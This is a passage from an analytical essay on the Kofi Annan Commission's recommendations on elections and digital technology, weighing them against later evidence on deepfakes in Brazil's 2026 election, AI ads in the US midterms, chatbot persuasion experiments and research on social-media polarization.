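Some of the recommendations are little more than good intentions. Others are specific enough for a legislature or a company to act on, and the most important of these is compulsory data access. Governments would require the large platforms to give certified academic institutions privacy-protected data, so that researchers could audit algorithms and study the link between online hate and real violence. This would directly address the YouTube problem. The Commission did not say who would certify the institutions, which matters a great deal where the government controls the universities.

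The Commission recognized that online political advertisements help poorer candidates because they cost less than television advertisements. But a campaign can also test hundreds of versions of an advertisement and send contradictory promises to different small groups, without each group knowing what the others were promised. The Commission therefore wanted platforms to publish each political advertisement, who paid for it, how much they spent and whom they targeted. It also wanted a legal minimum audience size to make it harder to target very small groups of voters, but it did not propose a number.

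A pause on paid political advertisements for at least 48 hours before voting would stop campaigns from advertising falsehoods that opponents have no time to answer. Supporters could still forward the same falsehoods themselves.

All these rules depend on a definition of political advertising, which the Commission left to legislators. It explained why the task is hard, citing a razor company's advertisement about sexual harassment and newspapers that pay to promote their political reporting. Russia's Internet Research Agency, a state-linked troll operation, also paid to run propaganda on Facebook around the 2016 American election. Most of it concerned issues such as immigration and did not mention a candidate, so a narrow definition would miss much of it.

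Platforms would also have to label accounts that use automation, or face fines. The Commission chose labels to protect anonymity, which it considered essential for people in repressive countries. Labels help readers see when software has inflated a story's popularity. They would do nothing about the paid human trolls whom the Commission described in India and the Philippines, or about the genuine supporters who spread most of the disinformation that Bandeira and Braga traced in Brazil.

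The Commission recommended requiring human review of any post that reaches a certain level of popularity, to catch dangerous posts before they spread too far. It did not set that level. It also asked platforms to hire more reviewers who know the local language and culture. The plan fits Facebook much better than encrypted WhatsApp, which Chinchilla described as the preferred messaging app in Africa and Latin America.

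The proposed convention on foreign interference would distinguish legitimate help, such as training for election observers, from covert manipulation. The Commission wanted democracies to put this distinction in writing because defenders of Russia's conduct in 2016 claimed that Western support for parties and civil society abroad was no better. The convention would cover only governments and their agents, so it would not apply to the Commission's own example of American anti-abortion groups advertising to Irish voters before the 2018 referendum.

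The recommended pledges had a precedent in Nigeria. In January 2015, with Annan as a witness, the presidential candidates promised not to incite violence along religious, tribal or ethnic lines. More than 800 people had died in violence around the previous election. The Commission called the agreement "a clear success" on the evidence that the candidates renewed it and other countries copied it, but gave no figures for violence in 2015.

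The Commission wanted platforms to sell political advertisements only to those who had signed such a pledge, and to reject advertisements that broke it. Stedman told the Freeman Spogli Institute that Facebook could use this test to reject deepfakes and outright lies about an opponent. That is hard to reconcile with the Commission's warning against making companies "arbiters of truth", since someone at Facebook would have to decide which advertisements were lies.

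The Kofi Annan Foundation's *Introducing a new tool to Predict Election-Related Violence* (2023) describes at least a partial successor to the index of vulnerable elections. The tool forecasts violence, a narrower task than the Commission had in mind.

### Mexico's partnership in 2018

The Commission's most detailed example of building capacity came from Mexico. Before the 2018 elections, the electoral institute, INE, signed cooperation agreements with Facebook, Twitter and Google. Facebook added buttons that led users to INE's website, and Google helped voters find their polling stations.

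INE also supported Verificado 2018, a fact-checking project that brought together more than 60 organisations. Voters could send it a claim through WhatsApp and get an answer, which let fact-checkers reach users of a network they could not monitor. The project answered 400 inquiries and made 50 videos.

INE's own system, Certeza 2018, searched social media for keywords linked to election rumours. Staff assessed what it flagged, chose a response, gathered evidence (sometimes with help from field workers), and sent a correction to the media. On election day they identified 217 cases of disinformation.

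The Commission, which took its account from INE's own publication, called this a "ground-breaking and effective model". The account shows that INE was well organised, but the figures measure what the partners did, not whether voters believed them. Stedman was more careful and said that such partnerships had "often" succeeded. The scheme relied on agreements that the companies had signed voluntarily, which bears on the most difficult question in the report.

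### Voluntary codes or law

Chinchilla had addressed that question before the Commission began work, in an interview at the University of São Paulo on 21 August 2018. She placed herself near the political centre but said that on internet regulation she was "almost libertarian". She thought the internet was the freest space humanity had ever created, and that governments should not regulate it in response to the most immediate problems. She accepted that false news and foreign interference called for some measures, but wanted these to involve everyone with a stake in the internet, rely more on voluntary codes of conduct than on laws that compel or punish, and teach young people to cope with digital technology.

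The report Chinchilla signed recommends that governments "compel" platforms to hand over data, disclose who buys political advertisements and label bots, with fines for failing to label them. The Kofi Annan Foundation repeated the call for compulsory data access in its launch statement, which quoted her.

The case for compulsion rests largely on platforms' broken promises. According to Stedman, progress at Persily's Social Science One was so slow that the researchers waiting for Facebook's data "lost patience". A company has little reason to volunteer evidence that its product does harm. Some platforms had asked legislators for direction on political advertising, and the Commission thought these decisions were too important to leave to businesses that maximise profit. *La regulación de plataformas digitales como tarea democrática urgente* (2026), a statement from PUEDJS, a programme at Mexico's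 national university, similarly argues that platforms' own rules are no longer enough.

The Commission also supplied much of the case against laws that require platforms to remove content quickly. Germany's NetzDG law of 2017 allows fines of up to 50 million euros if a platform fails to remove "clearly" unlawful content within 24 hours of a complaint. Platforms therefore have little time to consider context and good reason to delete content when in doubt. A United Nations expert on free expression warned that the law would encourage "precautionary censorship". Authoritarian states, including Russia and Venezuela, then passed copies of it. Journalists in Venezuela can't count on the courts to restrain the government as German courts may.

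Supporters of voluntary action could also cite the Mexican agreements and Facebook's work in Germany as successes. Von Hein reported that Stamos told a Munich audience the company had worked with Germany's federal cybersecurity office before the 2017 election and deleted thousands of fake accounts. But voluntary codes can also threaten free speech. Under the European Union's 2016 code on hate speech, companies agreed to remove illegal posts under their own rules, and civil liberties groups complained that this left the companies with too much power.

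The Commission's position is more consistent than it first appears, because NetzDG punishes companies for what they leave online, while most of the Commission's compulsory measures would make them reveal information. A law that opens YouTube's records to researchers gives YouTube no reason to delete a lawful video. The distinction is not perfect, because the 48-hour pause restricts what campaigns may publish, and an authoritarian government could use disclosure rules to identify who paid for an opposition advertisement. Even so, the case for compulsory data access is stronger, since voluntary sharing had already failed and the research cannot proceed without the data.

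It is harder to tell how far Chinchilla agreed. In 2018 she expressed a preference but did not rule out every law. In October 2019 she wrote that attempts to hold companies accountable would start "necessary debates" about privacy, economic freedom and free speech, but she did not take a side. In her foreword to the report, she wrote of wanting to "encourage" action by authorities and companies, a softer word than "compel", which the recommendations use. She does not appear to have said publicly that she changed her mind. In *Laura Chinchilla Miranda, Former President of Costa Rica* (June 2026), Lilienström quoted her as calling digital governance a global public good that needs new approaches to protect and finance it. Those approaches could be codes, laws or both.

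## How the claims and proposals have fared since 2020

### Deepfakes in Brazil's 2026 election

In 2019 Chinchilla had to invent an example of a political deepfake. In 2026 Brazilian researchers at VigIA, a project of the fact-checking agency Lupa, counted 554 political deepfakes in about six weeks of campaigning before the first round of the general election (Bezerra, 2026, *Deepfakes são maioria entre conteúdos de IA publicados antes das eleições*). By the end of September they had examined 972 of the 1,941 suspicious election posts they had logged, using three detection tools and then their own judgement, and had confirmed the use of AI in 920.

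VigIA counts an item as a deepfake only if it shows a real person saying or doing something that never happened. Many of the 554 deepfakes showed journalists delivering false news or celebrities endorsing a candidate. Verificado's *Cómo la inteligencia artificial está influyendo en la desinformación electoral en Brasil* (2026) identifies false endorsements as the most frequent use of AI in the campaign, with millions of views. Candidates and parties posted 29 of the deepfakes, and ordinary users, including anonymous accounts, posted the other 525. Similarly, genuine supporters had spread most of the false stories that Bandeira and Braga traced in 2018.

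These figures are minimum counts. VigIA started from posts that looked suspicious, so it might have missed very good deepfakes, and it did not measure what share of all election content was fake. About 45 percent of the 920 items promoted a candidate, roughly a quarter attacked someone, and a similar share was humour or satire.

Brazil had strict rules against this. The electoral court banned deepfakes of candidates, required labels on AI-made content and threatened offenders with loss of their candidacy or seat, according to Infobae's *La OEA alertó por la desinformación que circuló antes de las elecciones* (2026). It also signed agreements with seven social networks and three AI companies. Yet only about 40 percent of the items in Bezerra's article carried a label. By the eve of the run-off, the count had risen to 1,423 items, 54 percent of them unlabelled, according to The Rio Times' *Brazil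 Study Finds 1,423 AI Election Posts* (2026).

Official campaign accounts labelled their AI content more often than other accounts did. They posted about a quarter of the 920 items and left 75 unlabelled, which implies that they labelled around two-thirds. Everyone else labelled about a third. The court can take away a candidate's seat, but it can't threaten an anonymous account with that penalty.

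Defining deepfakes also caused trouble in Brazil. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Brazil is defining what a deepfake is, five weeks before it votes* that the electoral court had expanded its rules because an AI avatar of Jair Bolsonaro was used in the campaign to get around a ban on his communications. Days later, the journalist Gustavo Ribeiro (2026) wrote in *Brazil's electoral court defines deepfakes. And lets one go* that the court had settled on a definition, then decided that it did not cover the campaign's most discussed deepfake, apparently this avatar. OAS observers complained that the electoral courts had no consistent criteria for real or AI-made images of people barred from politics, according to NovoEste's *OEA elogia eleição no Brasil, mas aponta preocupação com desinformação* (2026).

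The OAS mission, headed by former OAS secretary-general José Miguel Insulza, can be roughly compared with the one Chinchilla led in 2018. It reported a mass spread of false information before the first round and found the unfounded attacks on the voting system particularly worrying. Chinchilla's observers had recorded such attacks eight years earlier. The voting system was still one of the main targets of false content, though AI had changed how people made it.

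The run-off on 25 October then tested mutual security. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva beat Flávio Bolsonaro, Jair's son, by 51.79 to 48.21 percent. Gonzalez Tomadin (2026) reported in *La OEA validó el resultado electoral en Brasil* that the OAS found the official figures matched its own and saw no reason to question them. Flávio Bolsonaro refused to concede and said he would ask the courts to annul the election.

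A Supreme Court judge had kept polling stations open for two extra hours because of transport problems, and Bolsonaro said this favoured his opponent. His own team had asked for more time because of heavy rain, according to Capoccia (2026), in *Le elezioni in Brasile sono sempre un laboratorio per la disinformazione*. Some lawyers thought the extension had no legal basis, but judges on both of the country's top courts ruled out an annulment. Bolsonaro's party accepted the defeat. The episode supports the Commission's emphasis on whether losers trust the process, and shows that a politician can attack that trust with a real court order as well as with a fabricated video.

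### The American midterms and the question of effect

Campaigns themselves paid for many of the AI-made videos in the United States. The Wesleyan Media Project, an academic group that tracks political advertising, had found 33 AI advertisements by May 2026. By 4 September it had found at least 164, with spending of just under $80 million, according to its report *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). In October the count was 220 and spending was $137 million, up from less than $50,000 in the 2024 cycle, according to an AFP story carried by eNCA, *AI ad blitz distorts US midterms* (2026). After the vote, Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026) put spending at $187 million and attributed 90 percent of the advertisements to Republican-affiliated groups.

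The money was spent on promotion, so the totals do not mean that AI video is expensive to make. The project considers its tally an undercount. It found that 27 percent of the October advertisements carried an AI disclaimer, but that share may well be too high because it found the advertisements partly by searching for disclaimers.

There is much less evidence that any of this changed how people voted. Javaid (2026) noted in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* that James Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates, won his Senate race in Texas. New York University's Center on Tech Policy thought such material was probably better at mobilising supporters and raising money than at changing voters' choice of candidate.

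Talarico's victory is weak evidence about the effect of the deepfake advertisements, though. He might have won by more without them, or they might have backfired, and a single result cannot show which happened. To measure the effect, researchers would need to compare voters who saw the advertisements with similar voters who did not. For now, it is safer to say that nobody has shown a large effect than to say there was none.

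Chinchilla also expected people to stop trusting video altogether. In CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* (2026), experts said the real harm of the midterms may have been deeper division and lost trust, which is close to her view. Opinion polls are less direct evidence, because people can disapprove of fakes and still believe genuine footage. In a survey by the foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants, 73 percent called it unacceptable for a campaign to generate images or video with AI, and 95 percent objected to a video of an opponent saying something they never said.

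For *Deepfakes and Disinformation* (2020), Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick showed about 2,000 people in Britain versions of a deepfake of Barack Obama. The deepfake left more of them uncertain than deceived, and the uncertainty lowered their trust in news on social media. *The Liar's Dividend* (2025), by Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno, tested whether a politician can escape a real scandal by calling the story fake. In surveys of more than 15,000 American adults, the excuse won back some support when people had read about the scandal, but not when they had seen it on video.

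That is the best evidence against Chinchilla's prediction, but the surveys predate cheap, lifelike AI video. Voters also can't rely on chatbots to check a recording. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that most chatbots tested by the Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, could not identify AI-made images, audio or video, sometimes even their own.

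### From voice assistants to chatbots

Chinchilla's warning about single answers fits chatbots better than the voice assistants she had in mind, because people can ask a chatbot about a candidate, argue with the reply and ask again without opening another source. In the consultants' survey, one in five American voters planned to use AI to research a race on their ballot, and about twice as many had already received election information from an AI search summary. Only 1 percent called AI their most credible source, according to Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026). The left-wing group Run for Something has built a tool that tracks what chatbots tell people about candidates and suggests ways to change it.

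The strongest evidence that a chatbot can shift political views comes from two papers published in December 2025. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Hause Lin and colleagues had people talk to a chatbot that argued for one of the two leading candidates in a national election. In the United States, the chatbot for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the chatbot for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, voters who opposed the chatbot's candidate moved about 10 points. These effects were larger than researchers usually find for television advertisements.

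*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, examined what makes chatbots persuasive. The study tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain, covering 707 political issues. Extra training for persuasion raised a model's effect by up to 51 percent, and better instructions raised it by up to 27 percent. The most persuasive models filled their replies with factual claims, but the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Lin and colleagues similarly found that chatbots persuaded mostly with facts and evidence, some of it wrong, and that those arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims.

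Both teams told the chatbots to persuade and paid people to talk to them. This differs from a voter asking a neutral question at home, and a campaign would first have to get an opponent's supporters to start the conversation. A shift of a few points on a scale also doesn't mean that a few percent of votes would change, since most people who move that far would still vote as before. The experiments show what a company or campaign could do, which was Chinchilla's concern, but not that any has done it.

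Chatbots have done better in some tests of ordinary use. In a British experiment, people who researched political issues with a chatbot learned about as much as people who searched the web (Lennart Luettgau and colleagues, *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, 2025). The chatbots tested by the Brennan Center consistently rejected conspiracy theories about rigged voting machines and mass fraud.

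Chatbots did worse at direct voting advice. Before the Dutch election of October 2025, the country's data protection authority gave four chatbots the profiles of voters for different parties and asked which party each voter should choose. In 56 percent of cases, the chatbots put either the far-right PVV or the left-wing GroenLinks-PvdA first, whatever the voter had asked for, even though parliament had more than a dozen parties. This is the closest case to the harm Chinchilla described, although it looks like a failure of the technology rather than a company's plan to favour anyone.

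### Whether social media polarizes

The best-known support for the Commission's view that social media does not cause large-scale polarization comes from later experiments that academics ran with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, around the 2020 American election. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Andrew Guess and colleagues replaced some users' ranked feeds with chronological ones for three months. The users spent less time on the platforms, but their hostility to the other party did not measurably change. Brendan Nyhan and colleagues cut content from like-minded sources on Facebook by about a third and also found no effect on polarization.

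The study lasted three months, a short time to undo habits formed over ten years. Other researchers later pointed out that Facebook had introduced emergency measures against misinformation during the study, so the feed used for comparison was not the usual one.

Newer experiments used X, formerly Twitter, without the company's cooperation. For *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues built a browser extension that moved hostile and antidemocratic political posts up or down the feed. They tested it on 1,256 Americans for ten days during the 2024 campaign. People who saw fewer of these posts felt about 2 points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more felt about 2 points colder. The team compared this with about three years of change in the American population.

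Germain Gauthier and colleagues ran a longer test in 2023, published as *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026). Over seven weeks, switching users from a chronological to a ranked feed shifted some of their opinions to the right, for instance on the war in Ukraine and the criminal cases against Trump. Switching the ranking off did not shift them back, perhaps because users had already followed new accounts. Neither switch significantly changed affective polarization.

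These results are compatible because Piccardi and colleagues changed how much hostile material people saw, while the other teams changed the whole ranking, which altered many things at once. Together, the results support the Commission's narrower claim that social media can intensify existing hostility, but they do not justify its confidence about the large-scale effect, because no experiment has compared a country with social media to the same country without it.

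American evidence is a poor guide to Brazil or Kenya because much political content there travels through WhatsApp, which does not rank private messages by how long they hold attention. In a Brazilian experiment reported in *Misinformation Beyond Traditional Feeds* (2025), Tiago Ventura and colleagues asked some WhatsApp users to avoid photos, videos and audio in the weeks before the 2022 election. Those users saw fewer of the false rumours then circulating, but they were no better at telling true from false and no less polarized.

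This counts against Chinchilla's WhatsApp argument, since exposure fell but beliefs didn't change. It doesn't refute the argument, because a few weeks may be too short and the people around these users kept receiving the rumours. An experiment in Bosnia and Herzegovina gives another reason for caution. Nejla Asimovic and colleagues found in 2021 that people who left Facebook during a week of war commemorations came to think less of other ethnic groups, mainly where they had little offline contact with them. In a divided town, Facebook may be one of the few places where neighbours from different groups meet.

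### Data access and political advertising

Compulsory data access, the Commission's most important proposal, is now law in the European Union. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request internal data from platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The detailed rules took effect on 29 October 2025. A researcher must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can protect the data. The Commission had left open who would certify researchers. Under the Act, the national regulator in the country where the platform is based, often Ireland, decides whether to approve them.

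Enforcement has been slower. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made it too burdensome for researchers to obtain even public data. In December it fined X 120 million euros, partly for obstructing researchers and keeping a deficient archive of advertisements. The law also covers only research into risks within the EU, so someone studying YouTube's recommendations before a Kenyan election cannot use it to demand data. The Kofi Annan Commission most wanted data on elections like that one.

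The EU's regulation on political advertising has applied in full since 10 October 2025. Each advertisement must carry a label stating who sponsored it, what it cost, which election it concerns and whether it was targeted. Advertisers may use personal data for targeting online only with explicit consent, and sponsors from outside the EU may not advertise in the three months before a vote. The regulation covers advertisements by or for political actors and messages designed to influence a vote. The second category would include many of the issue advertisements that troubled the Kofi Annan Commission.

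Google and Meta responded by ending political advertising in the EU, citing legal uncertainty and the difficulty of complying. The Kofi Annan Commission had wanted such advertising to continue openly. Small parties can no longer buy cheap advertising on these platforms, and researchers have fewer labelled advertisements to study. Defenders of the law can reply that withdrawing was a business decision and that less micro-targeting is itself a gain. Both points have merit, but the withdrawal showed that a disclosure rule can have the effect of a ban if companies stop selling political advertisements rather than comply.

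Google stopped selling political advertisements in Brazil in May 2024, after the electoral court demanded a detailed archive of them. Brazilian rules also banned paid online campaigning from 48 hours before a vote until 24 hours after it, much like the pause the Commission proposed. At the midterms, the United States had no federal requirement to label AI in political advertisements, although some states had their own rules. The similarities between these laws and the Commission's proposals do not show that the Commission influenced any of them.

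The commission's advice to invest in election authorities is still relevant. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reports that the first lesson from a meeting of researchers shortly before the midterms was that election officials need more money, expertise and coordination to deal with AI. Larry Norden of the Brennan Center told Hendrix that misinformation had increasingly exposed these officials to threats of violence (*How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*, 2026).

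### What Chinchilla says now

Chinchilla has been president of the Club de Madrid, an association of former democratic presidents and prime ministers, since January 2026. She still lists disinformation and polarization among the causes of democratic erosion. Her description of digital governance as a global public good, which Lilienström quoted in June, is at least more ambitious than the voluntary codes she favoured in 2018. A global approach would also address a gap in European law, whose data rights stop at the EU's border and so do little for a Kenyan voter. But it does not settle who should pay, or who could compel a company to comply.

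Diario las Américas announced that Chinchilla would attend a dialogue of former heads of government, organised by Grupo IDEA, on how to protect well-being under AI without sacrificing freedom. The newspaper's headline instead quoted her warning that public "acceptance" of hard-line governments puts democracies in question.
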